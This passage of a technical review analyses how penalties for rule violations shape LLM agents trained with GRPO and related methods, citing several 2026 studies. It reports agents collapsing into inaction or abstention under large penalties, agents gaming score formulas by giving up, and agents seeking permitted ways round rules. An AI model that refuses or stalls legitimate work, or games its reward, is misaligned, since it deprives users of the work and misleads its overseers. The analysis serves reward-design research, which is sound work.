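In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the same order of operations for a different reason. They noticed that GRPO gives identical advantages to groups that a designer would want to treat differently. Take two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the attempts have totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives exactly the same advantages, even though the better attempt now satisfies both goals instead of one. (They use the sample standard deviation, which makes these numbers slightly smaller than the convention used above.)

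GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, works in three steps:

1. Within each group, it normalises every reward separately.
2. It multiplies the normalised rewards by their weights and adds them up.
3. It normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

After the second step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41.

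For a penalised score, this means λ no longer cancels within a group. If attempts differ only in the violation flag, a violating attempt's advantage before the third step is proportional to λ. In the example with seven careful attempts, the hurried attempt's average advantage becomes about 0.42 − 0.13λ. It turns negative when λ exceeds 3.2, fairly close to the threshold of 4 that the score implies. The third step scales the whole batch by the same factor, so it doesn't change which behaviour the update favours.

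Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on competition maths with a reward that an answer earned only if it stayed within 4,000 tokens, a rule much like a violation flag. On problems from the AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO exceeded the limit in 2.1% of answers and solved 50.2% of problems. With GDPO, it exceeded the limit in 0.2% and solved 53.1%.

GDPO didn't make the weights fully reliable, however. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no consistent effect with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly led to more long answers. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and a model tends to learn the easier goal first regardless of the weights. If a critical rule is harder to keep than the task is to complete, the agent will therefore tend to learn the task first, even if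 the designer wants it to put the rule first.

### What separate normalisation costs

An optimiser that normalises task reward and violations separately no longer maximises R − λV, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. In *BalCapRL*, a paper on training models to describe images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that under GRPO, if the other attempts stay the same, an attempt's advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards, whereas separate normalisation can give two attempts with the same sum different advantages. They regard this as a benefit because it preserves more information, but it is an error if the designer wants to maximise the sum.

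Normalising the task reward and the violation flag separately can even reverse the order of two attempts. Suppose a group of eight contains three clean successes, four violating successes and one clean failure, with λ = 1.2. The clean failure scores 0 and a violating success scores −0.2, so the failure ranks higher. But failures are rare in this group and violations are common, so the standard deviation of the task reward, σ_R, is 0.33 and that of the flag, σ_V, is 0.5. After separate normalisation, the clean failure gets −1.45 and each violating success gets −0.82, so training pushes the agent harder to avoid failing than to avoid breaking the rule. The effective penalty within a group is λσ_R/σ_V, so the same λ penalises rare violations more heavily than common ones.

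Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, raise a related objection. They train agents to talk with simulated dementia patients, and they count conduct such as encouraging a patient to take a second dose of medicine as a safety violation. They point out that because safety is one of five normalised signals under GDPO, an attempt with a goal score of 8 and a violation could get a higher advantage than a safe attempt with a goal score of 5. They don't report how often this happens. The same reversal can also happen with a weighted sum of raw rewards if the penalty is too small. In their tests, agents broke a safety rule in 7.6% of episodes when trained with GDPO, 11.5% with GRPO and 2.1% with their own method, T²-GRPO, which replaces the advantage of every violating attempt with a fixed negative value.

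Their GDPO formula normalises the safety signal and adds it to the others without a weight. If that signal is the flag multiplied by a penalty of 5, the value they list for this baseline, the normalisation cancels the 5. To avoid this easy mistake, the designer has to apply λ after normalising the flag, as Liu and colleagues do with their weights.

Separate normalisation can also give minor signals too much influence, because it scales all signals to the same spread before weighting them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and lessons, describes four attempts at GDPO-style training, none of which beat a single score that counted the secondary rewards only for correct answers. The diagnosis for the first attempt was that normalising five signals separately had diluted the correctness signal. This is weak evidence, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran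 out of memory. In Wang's experiments, normalising the prediction bonus separately prevented the collapse, but success reached only 31.2% in the main run, compared with 49.5% without any bonus.

### Dropping the standard deviation

A simpler change, known as Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the group mean without dividing. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that for a reward of 0 or 1, the expected update is then (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the average success rate. The same argument works for the penalised score, so the update points, on average, in the direction that raises E[S] fastest. Each violation counts for exactly λ points, and the hurried refund agent loses as soon as λ exceeds 4.

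Dividing by the standard deviation does less harm when the reward is a single 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that GRPO maximises a quantity that always rises with p. On any one task, a policy that succeeds more often therefore still scores higher, and the division only gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks. A penalised score lacks this guarantee, because it combines two quantities and the division changes how much each counts relative to the other. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) scales rewards by the difficulty of each task and notes that GRPO preserves this scaling only without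 the division.

The experimental results conflict. Dropping the division rescued Wang's agents, but when Liu and colleagues dropped it in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, the model never learned the required output format. It formatted 0% of its answers correctly, compared with 76% for GRPO and 81% for GDPO, although its calls were about as accurate as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the format reward may have been too weak to learn from without the division. It ranged only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and GRPO's division amplifies the format reward whenever the attempts in a group are equally correct.

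Both outcomes are consistent with the weights having their stated effect once the division is removed. Wang's bonus became minor, as intended. A designer who relied on the division to strengthen a small λ would need a larger one. Large penalties also become harder to train with, because nothing limits their size. In the group of four at λ = 10, the violating attempt has an advantage of −7.25 and the clean successes have 2.75, so a few violations can dominate a training step.

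Prompt search that ranks candidates by mean score avoids this distortion because it doesn't divide scores by a group standard deviation. Dividing every candidate's mean by the same number wouldn't change the ranking anyway. At λ = 10, the careful refund agent averages 0.80 and the hurried one about 0.50, so the search keeps the careful one, provided the test set is large enough to include some of the hurried agent's violations. A developer who uses both methods with the same λ could therefore get a careful agent from prompt search and a hurried one from GRPO.

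## What experiments show about small, large and isolated penalties

Because training changes the effective penalty, a designer cannot tell from λ alone how an agent will behave after training. Three experimental papers from 2026 report both task success and the penalised behaviour for trained agents. In these experiments, adding a penalty to the task reward could cut violations with little loss of task success. Penalties that outweighed or replaced the task reward often left an agent that achieved almost nothing.

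### Rules that do not affect the result

Li and Shi built simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting, not repeating a request that was just refused, and reading a file before changing it. They call these rules outcome-neutral because breaking them doesn't decide whether the agent completes the task. Agents trained on task reward alone learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When the training also penalised violations, almost every episode was free of them, success stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. The result held over five training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, and for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

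Li and Shi train with more than R − λV. Their rule checker penalises each offending action and gives a small credit for an action that meets a requirement, such as running the check. They normalise these signals separately from the task reward, so λ does not cancel out as it does in basic GRPO. They also show the agent a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour early on, and they phase out the penalty and credit once the agent complies. Without the credit and the examples, the penalty no longer reliably produced agents that both succeeded and kept the rules.

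They repeated the test on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent solves tasks by typing shell commands. Here the checker flags destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or drop a database. The table gives averages over five training runs with the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
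| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The penalised agent took three times as many productive actions, so it was not passive. The difference in success is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real loss of a few points. Both agents fail about nine times in ten, so the result is weak evidence about whether a capable agent would keep its success. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist at higher success rates but say this still needs testing. The remaining violations, about two destructive commands in every three episodes, are far too many for a critical rule.

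Outcome-neutral rules are the easiest to enforce with a penalty. Breaking one gains the agent nothing, so the break-even λ is zero and any positive λ is enough in principle. λ must be larger if breaking the rule helps the agent, as when a refund agent skips a check to finish sooner and so serves more customers.

A very small penalty can work when violations get in the way of the task. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents that search for objects by text command. Both started from the same model and trained for 100 steps with identical settings, except that one had an added penalty weighted at 1/40 of the reward for success. Violations, meaning actions that the environment doesn't allow in the current situation, fell from 9.87 to 4.65 per episode on one set of test tasks and from 10.12 to 5.09 on another, not counting the first in each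 episode. The penalised agent also succeeded considerably more often. This is a single pair of training runs. Disallowed actions also waste turns, so the penalty and the task reward favoured the same behaviour.

### Inaction as a measured result

Li and Shi saw the collapse with a penalty alone in experiments with Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, testing five training signals with three runs each. One signal was a penalty for every step that Lean rejected, with no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors and gets the best possible score. The three signals that gave only credit, for valid steps or for progress, kept success well above zero in every run. When the penalty was combined with a credit, two runs collapsed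 and the third reached 100% success.

These experiments explain inaction well but don't measure how often the penalised score causes it, because none of the five signals was simply the task reward minus a penalty. Rejected steps are also a normal part of proof search, and few designers would treat them as critical violations.

Still, R − λV can act like a penalty alone when tasks are hard, much as the small prediction bonus dominated the training of Wang's agents. If every attempt in a group fails, the update only discourages violations. An agent that almost never succeeds may therefore learn to stop acting before it earns any task reward.

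Credit can keep an agent active in this situation. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs that it could almost never fix. With task reward alone, the model stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode. Adding penalties for untested edits and repeated failed commands, and credit for running tests and making edits, raised productive actions to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and reduced the penalised behaviour. The model still fixed no bugs, and some of the rise in productive actions is unsurprising because the credit rewarded them directly.

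On an airline customer-service benchmark, some penalties led to inaction, apparently even with the task reward in place. Under generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call, the agent stopped making those calls and its reward collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect when Li and Shi phased them out early. A correct change requires the lookup anyway, so following the rule moves the agent towards success. None of the rules raised the average task reward above the level reached by training on task reward alone. Li and Shi think the remaining difficulty is working out which of the permitted changes the customer wants, which rules about permitted changes cannot determine.

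In question answering, the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues predict can happen quickly. Within ten optimisation steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but later started to recover, as their theory predicts.

The condition for that collapse was that answering everything loses points on average, and a similar condition could apply to agents. Suppose an untrained refund agent succeeds in 30% of episodes and breaks a rule in 40%. At λ = 2 it averages −0.50, while declining almost everything scores 0.05. The careful policy from the earlier example would score 0.66, but the agent has to learn it first, and declining is much easier to learn. Declining almost everything scores better than the careful policy only when λ is above 32.5, but it scores better than the untrained agent's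 behaviour when λ is above 0.625. A penalty that suits the final policy can therefore be far too large at the start of training.

Once the model has nearly stopped answering, a GRPO group rarely contains more than one answer. It then has at most two different scores, and the size of λ cancels out when GRPO normalises them. Che and colleagues show that training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, as if λ were 1. At λ = 4.5, the designer intended a threshold of 82%. The large penalty helps to stop the model from answering, but it no longer sets the threshold for the few answers that remain.

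### Four rules for designing a penalty

From these experiments, Li and Shi derive four rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act, and never optimise a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action during training, and that it can't easily game what the designer penalises or rewards.

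The third rule addresses a gap in the penalised score. A penalty for paying without an eligibility check makes unchecked payments less likely, but the agent can avoid it either by checking first or by not paying at all. Only the task reward favours checking, and only if the agent then completes the refund. A credit for the check reinforces it even in episodes that fail later. In Li and Shi's tests, removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. The two collapsed runs in Lean show that credit doesn't reliably make up for a badly chosen penalty.

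Credit has no effect if the agent never performs the action that earns it. Li and Shi tested this with a protected file that the agent could change only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the software reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even with the rule in its prompt, so training on rewards and credits failed completely. Adding one example of the correct procedure raised success on new tasks to 100%.

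The evidence on gaming is weaker. Li and Shi compared a rule-checking program with a language model that judged its own violations. The program resulted in 0.38 violations per episode and 33% task success, compared with 0.94 violations and no success for the self-judging model. They blame the model's false alarms, which made up about 6% of the violations it reported. The program's 33% success rate is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce, although Li and Shi describe the program as decisive in every run.

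Phasing out the penalty also needs care with critical rules. Li and Shi phase it out because lasting pressure to comply led to bloated episodes in some of their tests. Once the penalty is gone, the score again contains only task reward. This may be harmless for an outcome-neutral rule, which the agent gains nothing by breaking. But if skipping a check raises success, further training would favour skipping it again. The designer of a critical rule would have to keep the penalty or stop training once it is gone.

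### Stricter weights on tool calls and human help

Dong and colleagues compared two sizes of the same fixed penalties on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Their GRPO agents, which served as a baseline for their own adaptive prompt search, had the score

S = success − λ₁(tool excess − limit₁) − λ₂(human requests − limit₂)

Tool excess compares the agent's number of tool calls with the number in a reference solution. It is 0 if the numbers are equal, 1 if the agent makes twice as many calls and −1 if it makes none. Human requests are the average number of times per conversation that the agent hands the customer over to a person. The loose setting used weights of 1 and 2.5, and the strict setting used 2 and 4. The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter model, with tool excess as a percentage.

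| Domain | Success, untrained | Success, loose | Success, strict | Tool excess, untrained | Tool excess, loose | Tool excess, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (20 tasks) | 15% | 15% | 0% | 233% | 144% | 95% |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 45% | 30% | 12.5% | 88% | 55% | 13% |
| Telecom (40 tasks) | 25% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 124% | 32% | −17% |

Over all 100 test tasks, the untrained agent solved 31, the loose agents 22 and the strict agents 6. Every trained agent met the limits on tool calls and human requests, so compliance with the limits alone gives no reason to prefer the loose weights. The untrained agent exceeded the tool limit in all three domains.

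The formula explains much of the loss. It awards points for staying below a limit, and the limits have no influence on training because each one adds the same constant to every attempt. Suppose one agent completes a task with exactly the reference number of calls, another gives up without making any, and neither asks for human help. The first earns 1 point for completing the task. The second saves 100% of the reference calls, which earns 1 point under the loose weights and 2 under the strict ones. Giving up therefore ties with success under the loose weights and beats it under the strict ones.

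Not all the strict agents stopped acting. The airline agent still made almost twice as many calls as the reference solution, but it solved nothing. Dong and colleagues didn't train an agent with GRPO on task reward alone, so some of the decline from the untrained agent may come from the training itself. Comparing loose and strict weights avoids this problem, but the strict setting changed both weights at once, and each setting has only one reported result.

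With a smaller model of 8 billion parameters, the stricter weights led to more human requests, even though they penalised them. On the airline tasks, the untrained agent made 10 human requests per 100 conversations, the agent trained with looser weights made 20, and the agent trained with stricter weights made 60, twice the limit of 30. Their success rates were 0%, 30% and 15%, respectively.

This behaviour doesn't earn a higher score even under the strict weights. When both trained agents' test results are scored with those weights, the loose agent is about 2.2 points ahead, because it succeeded more often and used fewer calls and fewer human requests. Training under the strict weights therefore produced a much worse policy than the same model could reach, a mistake that an exact optimiser would have avoided. Among the 32-billion-parameter agents, however, the strict agent does score higher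 than the loose one under the strict weights in all three domains, so gains elsewhere in the score outweigh its lost success.

These penalties apply to operating costs that even a reasonable agent incurs, since some customers need a person and most tasks need tool calls. The designer therefore wants to limit these costs, not eliminate them. A critical rule has no acceptable amount of violation, but its flag, unlike these costs, can't fall below 0, so an agent that already follows the rule gains nothing by doing less. Penalising only the costs above the limit, as Pandit and colleagues do with harmfulness, would remove the bonus for giving up here too. The failure of the 8-billion-parameter agent is more relevant to critical rules, because a larger penalty on any behaviour helps only if training finds the policies that score best under it.

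### Zero or minus one for overspending

Two of the simplest scoring rules in Lamb and colleagues' comparison of budget rewards are gates, which replace an episode's whole score with a fixed value if the agent exceeds its budget. The two rules differ only in that value.

| Episode | Zero for overspending | Minus one for overspending |
|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 |
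| Success over budget | 0 | −1 |
| Failure over budget | 0 | −1 |

The agents wrote code to operate simulated apps or moved through a text-based grid. The main measure was the share of tasks solved within the budget. At each budget, Lamb and colleagues calculated how far each method fell short of the best one, then averaged these gaps over eight combinations of model, environment and type of budget. This average, which they call mean regret, was 3.33 percentage points for the zero rule and 6.00 for the minus-one rule. But the minus-one rule generally gave the best compliance.

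A simple case shows why both could happen. An agent close to its limit can stop and fail, or continue. If it continues, it finishes in time with probability p and otherwise overspends. Stopping scores 0 under both rules. Continuing scores p on average under the zero rule, so it is better than stopping even when p is 1%. Under the minus-one rule, continuing is better only when p is above 0.5, the same threshold as for answering a question when a wrong answer loses 1 point. The agent therefore gives up some successes to avoid a larger number of violations. Lamb and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that the stronger penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit.

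The rules also differ in which groups of attempts the model can learn from. Under the zero rule, an attempt that exceeds the budget gets a negative advantage only if another attempt in the group succeeds within budget. If none does, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The minus-one rule discourages overspending whenever some attempts in the group stay within budget, even if every attempt fails.

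A third method stopped each training attempt at the limit, so the agent could never overspend during training. Its mean regret was 7.56 points, more than twice that of the zero rule. Lamb and colleagues argue that letting an attempt overspend and then scoring it zero provides examples of overspending that training can discourage. This may also apply to critical rules in a simulator, where violations do no harm. Lamb and colleagues still recommend a cutoff in real use if the budget is strict, because no trained agent complied perfectly in every setting.

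### Graded and learned penalties

A penalty can also grow with the overspend, or change during training. The table compares several versions with the two fixed rules.

| Penalty for overspending | Mean regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Learned step plus graded penalty | 2.92 |
| Score of 0 | 3.33 |
| Graded by an S-shaped curve, starting at the limit | 3.82 |
| Score of −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned step only | 7.46 |
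| Graded in a straight line, starting at the limit | 14.01 |

The straight-line penalty is probably too weak. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 at twice the budget, so a successful run scores 0.95 when it is 10% over budget and 0.5 when it spends several times the budget, which is well above the score of a failed run that stays within budget. The S-shaped penalty is about 0.10 for a 10% overrun and 0.76 at twice the budget. Neither would suit a critical rule, because both barely penalise the smallest violations.

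The learned step is a learned multiplier that aims to keep overspending to at most 5% of attempts. Lamb and colleagues capped it at 1, or at 0.5 when they combined it with the straight-line penalty. If every attempt in a group overspends, the step cancels out, but the straight-line penalty can still separate a small overrun from a large one. If only some attempts overspend, the step separates them from the rest by its full amount, however small the overrun.

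When agents trained with either fixed rule exceeded the budget, though, they generally did so by comparatively little. This weakens the case for adding a graded penalty solely to keep overruns small, at least where the agent can see its remaining budget at every turn.

Most of these results come from one training run per method and setting, and the averages have no confidence intervals. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the straight-line method twice in one setting, success within budget differed by about 10 points between runs at some budgets, so the gap between 2.92 and 3.33 is too small to support a choice. The gap between 3.33 and 6.00 is only suggestive, though the compliance advantage of minus one recurred on a harder set of tasks and in a second environment. The training procedure also limited attempts with negative advantages to a quarter of each batch, which may have weakened every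 penalty. It did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so that distortion was absent.

Mean regret is the wrong basis for choosing whether to score violations of a critical rule at zero or minus one, because it treats every overspent run as an ordinary failure, even if the agent completed the task. A designer who cares more about avoiding violations should prefer minus one, which ranks a failure without a violation above every violation. The measured compliance rates may not carry over to rules such as eligibility checks. An agent can see its budget gradually run down, but it gets no similar warning before it skips a check.

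### Choosing λ from these results

All three studies support judging λ against the task reward that the agent can earn in practice. Agents that seldom succeeded rarely earned the maximum reward of 1, so a penalty could dominate what they learned. Before training, a designer can estimate the untrained agent's success and violation rates and compare its average score with the score for doing nothing. If doing nothing scores higher, a smaller initial λ, easier tasks or examples of compliant behaviour may prevent a collapse. The designer can then raise λ as successes without violations become common. This procedure fits the results, but none of the studies tested it as a whole.

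The experiments also give little support for choosing a very large penalty. Dong and colleagues' larger agents lost most of their success under the strict weights, and Lamb and colleagues' agents lost some of theirs with a penalty of minus one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested penalties up to 20 times their original size and found that a larger penalty does not necessarily stop an agent from looking for permitted ways round a rule.

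This conflicts with the guarantees for perfect optimisers, which can require penalties as large as λ = 300, the value calculated earlier for a violation rate of 0.1%. Lamb and colleagues' strongest fixed rule lowers the score of a success by 2 points, and Dong and colleagues' largest weight was 4. Neither study shows whether an agent could learn anything useful at λ = 300, or whether raising λ slowly to that level would work.

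None of the three studies tested a wide range of λ values on a critical rule that an agent could break to succeed more often. Li and Shi compared a penalty with no penalty, using rules chosen to be outcome-neutral. In the other two studies, extra spending could help the agent succeed, but a small overspend is not a critical violation. The tests were also too small to detect rare violations. Lamb and colleagues ran 672 episodes per budget on their main benchmark, and even if none had broken a rule, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. If none had broken a rule on Dong and colleagues' 20 airline tasks, the rate could be as high as 14%.

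## Gates, strict priority and learned multipliers instead of a fixed penalty

A designer who can't find a λ that deters violations and still leaves the agent active can use an alternative to a fixed penalty. The designer can cancel the reward for any episode that contains a violation, or end the episode when the violation occurs. Other options are to give avoiding violations strict priority over reward, to adjust λ during optimisation, or to use the surrounding software to make the forbidden action unavailable.

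### Scoring a violating episode as zero

The simplest gate multiplies the task reward by zero when the agent breaks a critical rule:

S = R(1 − V)

A success without violations scores 1, and every other outcome, including a success with a violation, scores 0. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight λ, and any clean episode with some task reward scores higher than every violating one.

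The gate is a weak deterrent because it takes away only what the episode earned, which is at most 1 point. Suppose haste raises the refund agent's success rate from 70% to 90% but makes it break a rule in a share ε of episodes, independently of success. The average gated score is then 0.9(1 − ε), which is above 0.7 for any ε below 22%. With a fixed penalty of 10 instead of the gate, haste raises the average score only if ε is below 2%.

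A failed episode already scores 0, so the gate doesn't discourage violations in it. If the refund agent can't find a customer's order, it can search other customers' records without lowering its score. The ranking of two policies therefore depends on which episodes contain their violations. The shortcut policy from the earlier example succeeds in 90% of episodes and breaks a rule in 30%. Its gated score is 0.60 if all its violations occur in successful episodes, but 0.70 if every failed episode also contains a violation. The careful policy scores between 0.68 and 0.70, so the two may score about the same. As with the violation flag, a second violation doesn't lower the score further, and under the gate the agent also has no reason to finish the task after the first. Scoring violating episodes at −1, as in Lamb and colleagues' stricter budget rule, ranks them below clean failures, but later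 violations still don't change the score.

Multiplication also goes wrong when rewards can be negative. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* points out that multiplying a negative reward by zero raises it to zero. An agent that has lost 10 points for wasted time could cancel the loss by breaking a rule. Multiplying by a fraction causes the same problem, since half of −10 is −5.

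The gate also gives the optimiser less to learn from. If an untrained agent succeeds cleanly in 5% of attempts and scores zero in the rest, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no clean success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Having several critical rules makes the signal even sparser, because an attempt that breaks one rule scores the same as an attempt that breaks four. Prompt search is less affected, since written feedback can still describe what went wrong in an episode that scored zero.

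### Ending the episode at a violation

Another option is to end the episode when the agent breaks a rule, so that it earns no further reward. The penalty is then the reward it could still have earned, which may be large at the start of an episode and zero at the end. If the refund agent skips the check and pays the customer as its last action, ending the episode doesn't reduce its reward unless the designer also withholds the reward for that step.

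Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, analyse a version of this method called constraints as terminations. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to bring its gripper to a target position under lunar gravity. At each step, any violation determines a termination probability δ between 0 and 1. The simulation continues, but the training algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For hard constraints, such as not falling over, any violation sets δ to 1 and cancels all reward from that step on. For soft constraints, such as a speed limit, δ rises with the size of the violation, up to 0.25 by the end of training.

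Trouble arises when the reward contains other penalties. Suppose the robot earns r⁺ for its task at a given step and pays a penalty ψ, multiplied by a weight w, for using power. After a violation, the step is worth

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − wψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − w(1 − δ)ψ

Termination therefore shrinks the power penalty along with the task reward. If the task reward is 2 and the power penalty is 3, the step is worth −1 without a violation, −0.75 at δ = 0.25 and 0 at δ = 1. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that power use and torque violations tend to rise together, since the violent movements that exceed a torque limit also use a lot of power. The power penalty therefore tends to be scaled down most when the robot is using the most power.

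Because the factor 1 − δ also applies to later rewards, termination in itself makes a violation attractive only if those rewards are expected to add up to less than zero. This could happen to an LLM agent that loses points for tool calls. Suppose each call deducts 0.05 points, and the refund agent needs ten more calls for a 30% chance of success. Continuing is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so a violation that ends the episode raises the expected score from that point to 0. Giving up would also raise it to 0, so the agent scores no better by giving up than by breaking the rule.

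Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid the problem by making every reward non-negative. They replace the penalty for power with a bonus proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. The exponential is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power rises. Multiplying a non-negative total by 1 − δ can never raise it, so termination can no longer reward a violation. After a hard violation, the robot still has no incentive to save power, because the bonus is multiplied by zero too. The change also rewards the agent at every step, which is harmless in their fixed ten-second episodes but would give an LLM agent that chooses when to stop a reason to stall. They argue for the change but did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison.

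In 5,000 test episodes on easy terrain, their robot never broke a hard constraint. It exceeded the speed limit 11.6% of the time, compared with 22.7% for a robot trained without soft constraints. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, exactly as far as the robot could travel in ten seconds at the 0.25 metres per second limit, so it sometimes had to choose between obeying the limit and reaching the target. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accept this as the intended behaviour of a soft constraint. They describe hard constraints as allowing no trade-off with reward, which is true when a violation is certain. But a small risk of violation reduces the expected remaining reward only in proportion to that risk, so the agent can gain from taking it, as it can under a gate. The termination probability also depends only on the worst violation at each step, so smaller simultaneous violations add no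 penalty.

### Fewest violations first, then reward

A selection procedure can give a rule strict priority over reward, which no finite weight can do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* builds on earlier work in which the agent separately estimates how many future violations and how much future reward to expect from each available action. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one among them with the most expected reward.

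The thesis gives the example of a self-driving taxi whose customer is waiting at the roadside. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

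The first comparison leaves 30 and 50 km/h, and the second selects 50 km/h. A penalised score would make the same choice only if λ were above 40. If every reward were ten times larger, λ would have to exceed 400, but the two-stage choice would stay the same. When every action leads to a violation, the agent takes the action with the fewest violations. The thesis also advises against discounting future violations when episodes have a fixed end, because discounting makes a distant but unavoidable violation seem less serious than it is.

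This procedure is very sensitive to estimation errors. An agent learns its estimates from experience, so two equally safe actions will rarely get identical values. If their estimated violations differ by 0.001, the agent discards the one with the higher estimate, even if it would have earned far more reward.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* therefore adds slack, so the agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin of the lowest. In its example, the first action has 0 expected violations and a reward of 10, the second has 0.2 and 15, and the third has 1 and 20. With no slack the agent picks the first, and with a margin of 0.3 it picks the second. The margin corrects for noise, but it also lets the agent accept 0.2 expected violations for 5 more points of reward.

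The margin the agent needs depends on how accurate the estimates are. If each estimate can be wrong by up to e, two equally safe actions can appear 2e apart, so the margin must be at least 2e to keep both. With that margin, the agent may also keep an action whose true expected violations are up to 4e above the lowest. An error of half a percentage point could let through an action that adds 2 percentage points of risk, which is a lot for a critical rule. The added risk can also accumulate over an episode, because the agent applies the margin at every decision.

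The thesis tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid with a simulated taxi. On the basic map, after two million training steps, the strict agent broke no rules and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. On a map with a short cut across a pavement, an agent with a margin of one violation took the short cut and earned more than the strict agent, which avoided it. The grid is small enough for the agent to store a value for every action in every situation. An LLM agent has too many possible actions for that, so it would need a model that estimates violations and reward for a few candidate actions.

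Prompt search can apply strict priority more easily, by ranking prompts on their measured violation rate and using task reward only to break ties. Sampling error then replaces estimation error. Suppose two prompts both have a true violation rate of 0.5%, and the search tests each on 500 tasks. About 82% of the time, their violation counts will differ by chance, and the search will choose the one with fewer violations, whatever their task rewards. Treating rates within 1 percentage point as equal would remove most of these accidental choices. The search should then compare each new prompt with the lowest rate found so far. If it compared each prompt only with the one it replaces, the violation rate could rise from 0.5% to 1.5% and then to 2.5% without any single step exceeding the margin.

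The thesis describes an earlier variant that uses a fixed threshold instead of a margin. The agent treats all actions with expected violations below the threshold as equally acceptable and chooses among them by reward. The thesis criticises the choice of threshold as somewhat arbitrary. For a whole policy, though, a designer may find it easier to name an acceptable violation rate than to set a penalty.

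### Learning the penalty from a limit

A constrained Markov decision process formalises this. It adds one or more costs, each with a limit, to the usual model of an agent that acts step by step for reward. With the violation flag as the only cost and d as its limit, the problem is to

maximise E[R] subject to P(V = 1) ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

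L = E[R] − λ(P(V = 1) − d)

The optimiser changes the policy to raise L, while a second rule changes λ to lower it. For a given λ, the limit only adds a constant, so the policy update is the same as for the penalised score. After each batch of episodes, the second rule adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation rate − d))

The step size η sets how quickly λ reacts. Suppose the limit is 5%, η is 4 and λ starts at 1. Three batches might give these updates:

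| Batch | Violation rate | Rate minus limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.25 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.10 | +0.40 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 2% | −0.03 | −0.12 | 2.28 |

With a learned multiplier, λ, the designer doesn't have to guess how many points will deter a violation. If the agent would respect the limit without a penalty, λ falls to zero and the penalty disappears.

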